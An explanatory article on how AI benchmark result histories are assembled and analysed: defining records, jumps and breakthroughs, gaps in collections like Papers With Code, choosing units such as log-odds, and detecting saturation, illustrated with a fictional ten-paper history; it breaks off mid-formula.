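# Measuring breakthroughs and research efficiency in AI from benchmark result histories

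## Benchmarks, records and result histories

A benchmark is a fixed test, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its result history is the list of all the scores that teams have published on it, with their dates. Researchers use these histories to decide which papers were breakthroughs, to estimate how much progress a given amount of research produced, and to compare the pace of progress in different fields. Most of the difficulty and disagreement comes from how people analyze the results.

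### Scores, records and jumps

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a typical benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of evaluation images that a system names correctly. The dataset is split because a system could otherwise memorise the answers.

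Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers also has to adopt the dataset and metric as a shared way of comparing methods. This tends to happen informally. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe a process in which a team chooses a dataset because it is convenient or available, the team's system becomes well known, and later teams have to use the same dataset to claim an improvement. So the benchmarks with long result histories are the ones that caught on, and they may not be the best tests of the skill in question.

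For a test of $n$ questions, each marked right or wrong, the score in per cent is

$$s = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the system answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. (Some metrics run the other way. Speech researchers count the share of words that a system gets wrong, so for them a lower number is better. Everything below assumes that higher is better.)

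Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a system's benchmark score as a measurement, much like a person's result on an intelligence test. The score estimates how well the system would do on new questions of the same kind, provided that the test questions are independent of the system (for instance, it wasn't trained on them), that they are drawn at random from a single source, and that there are enough of them. Broader conclusions need further assumptions, so a rising score on one set of photographs doesn't by itself establish that computers have become better at recognising images in general.

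A record is a score better than every earlier score on the same benchmark. Researchers usually call it the "state of the art", or SOTA. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, finds this phrase in eighteenth-century writing on technical subjects such as navigation, often as "the present state of the art". The older form is more informative, because a record is only the best result so far and doesn't show how good a system could be.

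The record curve plots the best score so far against time. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the scores in order of date, then after $k$ results the curve stands at

$$R_k = \max(s_1, \dots, s_k).$$

Result $k$ is a record if $s_k > R_{k-1}$, and its jump is $s_k - R_{k-1}$. The record curve therefore rises in steps and never falls. It leaves out every result that failed to beat the record, although those results are useful evidence of how many teams were trying and how close they came. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) include them in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* by drawing the record curve as a line and all the results as dots.

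Two more terms describe the shape of the curve. A trend break is a lasting change in how fast the record rises, whether or not it begins with a large jump. A breakthrough is a jump or trend break that meets a stated rule. Without such a rule the word means little, because two people can look at the same curve and call different jumps breakthroughs, both using the word in its ordinary sense.

There is some reason to trust the order of benchmark results more than the size of the gaps between them. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that systems that ranked high on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, mostly also ranked high on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. The ranking even held on ImageNot, which researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible.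 The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. If that holds generally, a finding that one system beat another is fairly likely to hold on other benchmarks, but the margin applies only to the test that measured it. According to the same essay, rankings are less stable for language models on benchmarks that pool many tasks, where adding a few weak systems to the comparison can reorder the strong ones.

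### How shared tests became the usual evidence

Computer buyers were using standard problems to compare machines by the 1960s. Orr and Kang describe the earliest influential case in AI, which came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. Several laboratories had proposed ways for a computer to read handwriting, but only the inventors of each method had evaluated it. Two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters and ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then rebuilt a method by Bledsoe and Browning, who had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, and found that it scored 19.6% on the new data.

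Both figures may well be correct, but they were measured on different characters, so they can't be put in one result history. Highleyman then offered to mail the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. Bledsoe used the shared data to train a system on the writing of 40 people and test it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data.

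The practice spread because funders had stopped believing researchers. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech scientist, Liberman (2010) traces this distrust to John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs. Pierce chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter, he also attacked speech recognition work as "an experience, not an experiment", accusing its researchers of building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite.

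From 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM worked on speech recognition by comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets, using a metric that a computer could calculate. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme at the US defence research agency DARPA in 1986, adopted this method and also made research groups compete under it. Liberman calls this the "common task method", and most later writers call it the "common task framework". It needs public training data, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. In DARPA's programme, the referee was the US standards institute, NIST.

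Many researchers hated official tests at first and complained of being back in kindergarten. Campolo, drawing on a later talk by Liberman, reports that the same people were soon testing their own systems as often as they could. Raji and colleagues note that evaluation, once done twice a year, could now be done every hour. The tests gave funders what Liberman called "proof of gradual progress", which kept the research funded for decades before the technology had a major commercial use.

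Liberman also concludes that speech recognition and machine translation became usable through a very large number of small improvements, "without any major breakthroughs". An obituary of the method's champion is not a neutral source on how well the method worked. But if he is even roughly right, a field can make a lot of progress without any one step standing out on its record curve.

Other fields followed. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s, but that most papers had one ten years later. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives David Aha much of the credit for the change in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. As a graduate student in the late 1980s, Aha set up a public repository of datasets at the University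 of California, Irvine, and researchers came to treat each dataset as a benchmark. The annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, then became the showcase for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write that the justification for a new algorithm largely depends on its beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that technology executives also use presentations to shareholders to quote their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

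Leaderboards rank systems by a single number, which makes results look more exact than they are. Church and Hestness complain that leaderboards rarely show which differences are larger than chance would produce. *Position* (2026) finds that most benchmarks still omit statistical significance, and that experienced researchers know small gaps in the rankings may mean nothing.

### Three questions

People bring three questions to result histories, and each needs something more than the scores.

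The loosest definition of a breakthrough counts every record as one. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a news article about a study of benchmark competitions, uses "breakthroughs" to mean outperforming existing benchmarks, but concludes that measuring a breakthrough should include other dimensions too. Ott and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 record curves from computer vision (work on images and video) and language processing into three groups by shape. The largest group, 460 curves, resembled continuous growth. Another 378 rose early and then flattened, either because research had stalled or because of saturation, when the top scores are too near the ceiling to tell systems apart. The remaining 241 stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply, which Ott and colleagues say might indicate a late breakthrough. This pattern is not conclusive, because a flat stretch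 can also mean that nobody was working on the problem.

Research efficiency is progress divided by research effort, and a benchmark's result history records only the progress. Effort can mean papers, people, money or computing power, so an efficiency figure is meaningless without the units for both progress and effort. The Netflix Prize shows how large the effort can be relative to the progress. In 2006 Netflix, then a film-rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. By Orr and Kang's account, about 40,000 teams formed, and it took until June 2009 for one of them to pass the mark, with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The leaderboard recorded the 10% improvement, but not the effort behind it or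 whether the system was put to use.

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied around 2,000 results from 25 popular benchmarks, linking each result to the paper and institutions behind it. They found that communities were more likely to improve the record if they spanned several institutions, mixed different kinds of organisation and kept working on a benchmark. This finding doesn't establish whether those communities made more progress per unit of effort or simply put in more effort.

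Rates of progress in different fields are hard to compare because benchmarks lack a common unit. Five points on an image test are not clearly equivalent to five points on a translation test. Ott and colleagues, using the public results collection Papers With Code, expressed each gain as a share of the total rise on its own benchmark, from the first result to the last record. In language processing, gains were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered around 2018 and 2019. Image classification had been active and improving since 2013, but computer vision as a whole showed no simple pattern. This unit is useful for dating the fast periods within a field, but it cannot be used to compare how far fields progressed, because the gains on every benchmark add up to 100% whatever the size of the total rise.

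### A running example

A fictional result history illustrates these problems. Ten papers report results over four years on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each worth 0.1 percentage points. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, which is the floor. Errors in the answer key limit the best possible score to about 97%, which is the ceiling.

| Paper | Date | Score (%) | Record? | Jump (points) |
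|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2019 | 62.0 | Yes | first result |
| B | June 2019 | 61.0 | No | |
| C | September 2019 | 63.5 | Yes | 1.5 |
| D | March 2020 | 80.0 | Yes | 16.5 |
| E | June 2020 | 80.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
| F | December 2020 | 79.5 | No | |
| G | June 2021 | 90.0 | Yes | 9.4 |
| H | January 2022 | 93.0 | Yes | 3.0 |
| I | June 2022 | 93.4 | Yes | 0.4 |
| J | December 2022 | 93.2 | No | |

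Seven of the ten results are records. Paper A has no earlier score to beat, so there are six jumps, which together raise the record by 31.4 points, from 62.0 to 93.4. D and G account for 25.9 of those points. B, F and J fall just short of the record at the time and would not appear on a plot of the record curve alone.

Which of the six jumps was the breakthrough depends on the definition. D is the obvious candidate because its jump was by far the largest and came only six months after the previous record. But G reduced wrong answers by a slightly larger proportion, from 194 to 100, compared with D's reduction from 365 to 200. Counting every record as a breakthrough would also include I, which gained four questions in a thousand.

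## Where the results come from and which are missing

The invented history came as a finished table of ten rows. For a real benchmark, someone has to find the papers, copy the scores, decide which belong on the same list and date each one. The choices made at each step can change which results count as records.

### Assembling a result history

Anyone collecting results first has to find papers that contain scores, since many papers discuss a benchmark without testing anything on it. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) tracked papers connected with LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms, and found results in only 551 of 1,053 candidates.

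Language models can now do most of the copying. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) describes a system that does this for research on graphs, which are networks such as molecules. A language model reads each paper's title and abstract and discards irrelevant papers. The system then matches the tables in each remaining paper to datasets and extracts the scores one dataset at a time, skipping ablations, which are test runs with part of a method removed. By 15 October 2026 it had collected 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers.

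Missing results are now a bigger problem than copying errors. When Ritzert compared six language models on one table of 26 results, every number they extracted was correct, but three models skipped nine rows that look a lot like ablations. The system also needs a paper's source files from the preprint server arXiv, which lacks about a fifth of the papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2022–2024.

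Next, each score has to be matched to the right version of the test. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) correctly treats "SWE-bench Verified" and "SWEBench-V" as one benchmark. It also merges the different years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. That suits its purpose of finding benchmarks that several companies rely on, but it would distort a record curve, because each year has new questions and a higher score might only mean an easier year. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, keep AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 separate. When a company doesn't give the version of a test whose questions change over time, they infer it from the model's release date and any footnotes.

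Sources sometimes disagree about the same system on the same test. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) uses 564 scores for 51 models, including 379 copied from papers and developers' documents and 159 produced for the audit. In 25 cases the published values conflicted, and the audit used the median. This is reasonable for comparing models, but in a result history it can create a score that nobody obtained, with no obvious date. Copying an old method's score from a newer paper is also risky. In Ritzert's collection, 67.1% of papers listed at least one method with a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it.

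Metrics where lower is better need inverting. An error rate of 6.6% becomes an accuracy of 93.4%, while a metric with no maximum, such as running time, can have its sign flipped. If the direction is wrong, the "best score so far" is the worst. Ott and colleagues found 662 metrics whose direction was always the same and 87 whose direction seemed to vary because of errors in the data, which they corrected by hand. Many benchmarks also have several metrics, each with its own record curve, and the 1,079 curves that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape came from only 654 benchmarks.

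The last choice is which date to give each result. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* uses the day a paper first appeared as a preprint, because official publication can come months or years later. Baack and colleagues put the usual delay at prominent AI conferences at five to six months. In the invented history, if a collector dated paper D by a conference in September 2020 but paper E by its preprint in June, E would get credit for a 17.1-point jump and D would not be a record.

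### Papers With Code and its successors

Until 2025, the largest collection of AI benchmark results was Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to their code and scores. It started in 2018 as a community project, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026). It joined Facebook AI in 2019, with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Authors and third parties could submit results, and the site also extracted tables from preprints automatically.

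Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA, which aims to replace the site, gives that month in *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), as does the online education company Coursera.

Researchers can still study many of the older benchmark histories because the *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, has files from the end of July, the month Papers with Code closed. They include about 576,000 papers, 300,000 links to code and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. López-Moreno and colleagues write that the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old benchmark tables and links to independent code, but this seems too pessimistic about the data. Still, the archive is a snapshot, so it lacks later records and the earlier ones that the site missed.

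Hugging Face said it would continue Papers With Code, but López-Moreno and colleagues point out that the company's platform only accepts results from models that are publicly available there and work with its evaluation tools. Papers With Code had no such rule. A record curve built from Hugging Face's results would leave out every record set by a model that its developer keeps private.

A closer replacement appeared in May 2026, under the old name. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, Niels Rogge (2026) reported that it had about 3,000 results one week after launch. The new site accepts blog posts and code repositories as well as preprints, and can show several metrics for one benchmark. AI agents read the papers, and Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, at first checked the results himself. The collection began with models supported by Hugging Face's Transformers software library,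 so its early coverage probably favours models that anyone can download.

### How many records were missing

The best evidence on completeness comes from the years when the original site was running. Ott and colleagues used a copy of its data from July 2022, covering 3,765 benchmarks (2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in language processing). Only 1,935 (51%) had results at three or more dates. A benchmark with results at just two dates can show at most one jump, which isn't enough to tell a fast period from a slow one.

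Dataset use was also very uneven. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and for vision datasets the figure was 5%. Ott and colleagues accept that gaps in the data may exaggerate the number of neglected benchmarks, but they think many really were never widely adopted.

To estimate how many records the site had missed, they picked 20 of its datasets at random, ten from each field. They used Google Scholar to find the papers that had introduced these datasets and every paper that cited them, which came to 7,595. They then read a random sample of 365 citing papers and counted 14 that reported a new record. If the same share held for all 7,595 papers, the expected number of papers with records would be

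$$7595 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 291.$$

Papers With Code listed records from 95 papers, so it seems to have had roughly a third of the records ($95/291 \approx 33\%$).

This figure is very uncertain because it depends on only 14 papers. Ott and colleagues chose a sample of 365 to get a margin of error of five percentage points, which is larger than the 3.8% share they estimated. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small proportions, runs from 2.3% to 6.3% for 14 out of 365. That corresponds to about 175 to 481 papers with records, and to coverage of 20% to 54%.

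Even this interval only allows for chance in the choice of papers. A different 20 datasets might have given another answer, and benchmarks missing from the site could not be chosen. It is also unclear whether the 14 papers represent all records or only the missing ones. Ott and colleagues describe looking for records that were "not currently covered by Papers With Code", but their calculation treats the 14 as a sample of all records. If the 14 were only the missing ones, the total would be about 291 + 95 = 386, and coverage would fall to 25%. Coverage could instead have been higher than they thought, because they used the site's own incomplete lists to judge whether a score had been a record. Some of the 14 may have beaten the best listed score but not the best published one.

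Ott and colleagues considered coverage of a third good enough for studying broad patterns. They also cite an earlier analysis by Koch and colleagues, which found that the missing papers mostly had few citations. This suggests that famous results are probably not the ones missing, but a little-cited paper can still hold a record.

### From papers to company announcements

Since then, many of the results that matter most have moved out of research papers. Baack and colleagues write that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place to compare general-purpose AI models. They collected data only from 2025, so they can't show how quickly this happened. They do show how hard it would be to build result histories from announcements.

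They went through 139 model releases from 11 developers by hand and recorded every benchmark in the main announcement. At least one benchmark appeared in 112 of the releases, and together these mentioned 231 different benchmarks. But 146 of the benchmarks, or 63.2%, appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single release, which gives only one point, too few for a record curve. Even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

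Baack and colleagues left out research papers and model cards, the technical documents that often accompany a release. Those documents may contain some of the missing scores, so the overlap between companies could be higher than these figures.

Companies also stop reporting scores on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best models already scored near the maximum on both. On a record curve, missing scores look the same as a halt in progress, although the newer models might well have scored higher. The paper also warns that companies can leave out a test for other reasons, such as cost or marketing.

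One answer is for an independent organisation to run the tests. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI had data on more than 40 benchmarks and listed 390 models in its model browser. It runs some benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for each model, and takes other scores from official leaderboards or primary sources. It gives the source of every score. Epoch AI concentrates on leading models from the main companies, the best downloadable models, models from outside the United States, and models for which it can estimate the computing power used in training. It can't test models that companies only use internally.

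This covers far fewer benchmarks than Papers With Code did, but the scores are easier to compare. It is also deliberately selective. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves out systems built around one test, such as the many specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. These systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks and could distort estimates of general ability, so excluding them makes sense for comparing models. But a record curve for SWE-bench Verified based on this dataset would miss any records they set.

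### What the gaps do to a record curve

A missing record merges two jumps into one. If paper G is missing from the invented history, paper H's jump is measured from E's 80.6 instead of G's 90.0, so it grows from 3.0 points to 12.4. G's improvement is then credited to H and dated seven months late. If both D and E are missing, F appears to set a record with a jump of 16.0 points, although it never held the record.

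Missing results can make a listed record's jump look too large but never too small, as long as the listed scores and dates are right, because the best earlier score on an incomplete list can't be higher than the best earlier score on the full list. Averaging over thousands of benchmarks therefore doesn't remove the error. Ott and colleagues' data should be a better guide to when a field was active than to how large its jumps were.

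If a collection covers a third of the records, most jumps would be wrong. To measure D's jump correctly, the collection must include both D and the previous record, C. If it lists each record independently with a probability of one third, the chance that it includes both is one in nine. At 54% coverage, the top of the interval, the chance is about three in ten. Real collections probably do better on famous papers, though the record just before a famous one may be obscure.

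Unreported failures don't change the record curve, but the effort spent on them goes uncounted. B, F and J didn't set records, but they were at least published. If another 20 teams had tried to beat E between June 2020 and June 2021 and published nothing, the history would still show only F's failure and then G's success, and we would greatly underestimate the effort that progress took.

Changing the test settings can make scores jump even when no system has improved. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch AI thinks the settings explain the difference but can't say which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts. A curve that switched from Epoch AI's score to Anthropic's would show a ten-point jump for one unchanged model,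 and only D's jump in the invented history was larger than that.

Answer format can matter just as much. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because the scoring gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. A later version could gain ten points by learning to write "Answer: B", without getting any better at science.

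## Rescaling scores and recognising saturation

Even when every score in a result history is right, the size of a jump depends on the unit used to measure it. In the invented history, paper D gained 16.5 percentage points from a starting score of 63.5%, and paper G gained 9.4 points from 80.6%. Anyone who calls D the bigger improvement is assuming that a point represents about the same improvement at both levels.

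### What a percentage point is worth

On the invented benchmark, one point is ten more correct answers. When the record is 63.5%, a new system can gain those ten from any of the 365 questions that the record holder got wrong. At 93.0%, only 70 wrong answers remain, and about 30 of those cannot be gained because of errors in the answer key, so the ten must come from the other 40. Those 40 are probably harder too, since earlier systems will mostly have solved the easy questions already.

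Points can also exaggerate an improvement. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a score as a sum over the difficulty levels of a test's questions. If a system improves only at a level where the test has no questions, its score doesn't change. Conversely, a slight improvement should raise the score sharply if many questions are about equally hard. If 165 questions on the invented benchmark were that close in difficulty, a slight improvement could have produced the whole of D's jump. The paper estimates each question's difficulty from the success rates of several language models, so a researcher could check for such clusters, but this requires results for each question, not just total scores.

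The meaning of a score depends as much on the metric as on the level. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined 2,298 benchmark datasets on Papers With Code and found that 77.2% reported only one kind of metric, most often accuracy. Accuracy is hard to interpret when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95% of the cases belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" scores 95%, so a rise from 95% to 97% closes two fifths of the gap between that program and a perfect one.

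Another common metric, F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the true positives that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Raising precision from 50% to 100% adds 17 points to F1 if recall is 50%, but 30 points if recall is 90%. F1 also leaves out the negative cases that a system gets right, so the score can change if the testers swap which class they call positive. Blagec and colleagues add that researchers use two different formulas to average F1 over many classes, which rarely give the same result. A point of F1 is therefore not equivalent to a point of accuracy, and F1 scores from two papers may not be comparable.

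### The six jumps in different units

There are several ways to rescale a score of $s$ per cent. One is its position between the floor $f$ and the ceiling $c$:

$$p = \frac{s-f}{c-f}.$$

Another is the share of the remaining errors that a new record removes. If the record rises from $s_1$ to $s_2$, that share is

$$\frac{s_2-s_1}{100-s_1}.$$

A third is the gain in log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, so the gain is

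$$\ln\frac{s_2}{100-s_2}-\ln\frac{s_1}{100-s_1}.$$

The last column of the table gives each jump as a share of the total rise from 62.0% to 93.4%, the measure Ott and colleagues used.

| Paper | Points gained | Share of floor-to-ceiling range | Remaining errors removed | Log-odds gained | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 0.02 | 4% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| D | 16.5 | 0.23 | 45% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
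| E | 0.6 | 0.01 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| G | 9.4 | 0.13 | 48% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| H | 3.0 | 0.04 | 30% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| I | 0.4 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

D ranks first on every measure except errors removed, where G is slightly ahead. But three of the columns must give the same order, because each divides the points gained by a constant (1, 72 or 31.4). Position between floor and ceiling still helps to interpret a single score. A's 62.0%, for example, is only 51% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

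The share of errors removed is easy to explain, and it makes sense when someone has to find and fix each mistake. One drawback is that the shares from successive results can't be added. D, E and G removed 45%, 3% and 48% of the errors remaining at the time, which sums to almost 97%, but together they cut the error rate from 36.5% to 10.0%, a reduction of 73%. Someone compiling the results who missed D and E would therefore credit G with the full 73%.

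The share of errors removed also depends heavily on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 97% and we count only the errors that a system could in principle avoid, G's share rises to 57% and D's to 49%. Paper I gained only four questions, but these were 10% of the avoidable errors. If the true ceiling were 93.5%, they would be 80%. The measure is therefore least reliable when scores are near the ceiling, which is also when people are most likely to want to use it.

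Log-odds take both right and wrong answers into account. D raised the odds of a right answer from 1.74 to 4, a factor of 2.30, and G raised them from 4.15 to 9, a factor of 2.17. The gain splits neatly into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{s_2}{s_1}+\ln\frac{100-s_1}{100-s_2}.$$

The log-odds gain is 0.23 + 0.60 = 0.83 for D and 0.11 + 0.66 = 0.77 for G, where the first term reflects the increase in right answers and the second the reduction in wrong ones. G removed a slightly larger share of its wrong answers, but D's larger proportional increase in right answers puts it narrowly ahead. Log-odds gains between successive records also add up to the total gain. They can look odd beside the raw scores, since C's 1.5-point gain and I's 0.4-point gain are almost equal in log-odds.

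D's lead in log-odds depends on the assumed ceiling. The calculation above assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%. If we instead use each score's position between the floor and a ceiling of 97%, D gains 1.04 and G gains 1.01. With a ceiling of 96%, D gains 1.07 and G gains 1.10, so G's gain is larger. Researchers are unlikely to know a real benchmark's ceiling to within a point.

There is also no compelling reason to choose log-odds over every other curve with a similar shape. A common alternative is the probit, which converts a score into a position on the bell curve. It gives D 0.50 and G 0.42, a much clearer lead. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes both as natural choices for scores that have a minimum and a maximum, but correctly notes that these limits don't make either uniquely right. The choice requires a further assumption about how ability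 turns into correct answers. Methods that combine many benchmarks into one capability scale make such an assumption explicitly.

It is sensible to try several units and see which conclusions hold in all of them. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares an accuracy gap on the easy part of a benchmark, from 17% to 62%, with the corresponding gap on real data, from 57% to 66%. The benchmark gap was larger in percentage points, in log-odds and in the proportion of errors removed, for all eight random seeds (repeat runs with different random starting values). The direction of the finding is therefore solid, but its size depends on the unit: the share of the gap that failed to carry over was 78.5% in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% in errors removed.

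In the invented history, D and G were much bigger jumps than the other four in every unit. Which of the two was bigger depends on the unit, and I would not expect more data from the same benchmark to show which it was.

### Shares of the total rise and distance to human performance

Ott and colleagues thought that the best way to compare record curves would be to set each benchmark's floor with a trivially simple program and its ceiling with expert human work. Almost no benchmarks have that information, so they let the scores define the range instead. In the notation used earlier, where $R_k$ is the record after result $k$, their relative improvement over a history of $N$ results is

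$$r_k = \frac{R_k-R_{k-1}}{R_N-R_1}.$$

The jumps in the numerator add up to the whole rise, so

$$\sum_{k=2}^{N} r_k = \frac{R_N-R_1}{R_N-R_1}=1.$$

This holds for any benchmark whose record rose at all. If another benchmark's record rose from 90.0% to 90.4% in two equal steps, each step would have a relative improvement of 0.50, almost the same as D's 0.53, but would add just two correct answers per thousand questions.

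Relative improvements also change as new records arrive. In June 2020 the invented record stood at 80.6%, so the total rise was 18.6 points and D had contributed 0.89 of it. By the end of 2022 D's share had fallen to 0.53 because later records had increased the total rise. Recent jumps therefore tend to look larger than they eventually will. The shares also depend on the first result. If the benchmark's creators had published a 40% score from a weak system before paper A, D's final share would be 0.31.

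One way to stop the range from moving is to fix its upper end at human performance. In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), Kiela, Thrush and colleagues at Contextual AI, a company that builds AI products for businesses, scaled each result $X$ as

$$\frac{X-\text{human}}{|\text{start}-\text{human}|},$$

where the start is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The first system then sits at −1 and humans at 0, and anything above 0 beats the human score. New results don't change the values of old ones, and the gains don't have to add up to any particular total.

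Like the share of the total rise, this is the points gained divided by a constant, so it can't reverse the order of D and G. But the sizes of their jumps depend on the human score. Suppose that one group of volunteers scores 90% on the invented benchmark. The range from A's 62.0% to the human score is then 28 points, D's jump is 0.59, and G exactly matches human performance. If another group scores 95%, D's jump is 0.50 and no paper in the history reaches human level.

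Comparisons between benchmarks also depend on the starting system. A five-point gain counts as 0.5 if the first system was ten points below humans, but as 0.1 if it was 50 points below. A strong first system therefore makes the later curve steeper. On the chart by Kiela and colleagues, systems passed the human score within a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and even faster on SuperGLUE, its intended replacement. The curves for later benchmarks are slightly less steep, but they don't show that progress had slowed, because those tests were harder and researchers had started to test models with few or no worked examples.

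### A test near its floor

The choice of unit makes an even bigger difference when most attempts fail. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as making an animated advertisement or drawing a floor plan from a client's measurements. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work.

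The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for a model released in November 2026, gives that model a score of 41.3% and the next best model listed, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 21.3%. Fable 5.2 therefore succeeded nearly twice as often, but its failure rate was only 25% lower (58.7% compared with 78.7%). The near doubling matters to a client who wants to know how much more work can go to an AI, but someone who has to step in whenever the AI fails would still have most of that work to do.

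The best score on the same test was 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for an older model, Claude Fable 5.

| Change in score | Points | Successes multiplied by | Failures removed | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% to 15.8% | 13.3 | 6.3 | 14% | 1.99 |
| 21.3% to 41.3% | 20.0 | 1.9 | 25% | 0.96 |

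The gap between the two newer models is larger than the earlier rise when measured in points or in failures removed, but about half as large when measured in log-odds. Both descriptions are accurate. Points seem the most natural unit for asking how much freelance work AI can do, since each extra project is one more finished job. Log-odds are better suited to asking how quickly the underlying ability is growing, but only if the curve they assume is about right at such low scores.

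Log-odds also magnify small chance differences between scores near zero. A score of 2.5% means six successes in 240 projects. One more success would have added 0.16 to the log-odds, roughly nine times as much as one more success adds at 41.3%. At zero successes the log-odds are undefined, so a researcher has to drop the result or add a small correction.

Rescaling cannot correct for a change in how the test works. The Center for AI Safety ran newer models with better agent software, including a second agent that criticised the work until the first one fixed it. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, against a default of $50. Some of the rise to 15.8% may come from these changes. The Center also built an automated judge and tuned it to match human evaluators on earlier models, which together had succeeded on 3.3% of projects. On two newer models, the judge gave success rates of 17.9%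 and 18.8%, while the human evaluators had found 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost perfectly. A result history based on that judge would therefore have shown the right models setting records but greatly overstated how much they improved on earlier ones.

### When the top scores stop separating systems

The worry near the top of the scale is saturation, but people define it differently. Kiela and colleagues called a test saturated when systems had passed the human score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rejects that definition because human scores are often missing or inconsistent, and because systems can still differ clearly after passing them.

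By their definition, a benchmark is saturated if the scores of its top systems are statistically too close to tell apart and also near the ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better method may separate the systems again. On a well-made test of a clearly defined skill, saturation can mean that AI has mastered the skill.

To measure this, they built an index from the scores of the best $k$ systems, normally five. Writing scores as fractions between 0 and 1, they estimate the standard error of a score $s$, its typical random error, as

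$$SE(s)=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\sqrt{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of test questions. The standard error of the gap between the best system and the $k$-th best is

$$SE_\Delta=\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2+SE(s_k)^2}.$$

They divide the gap by this error and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

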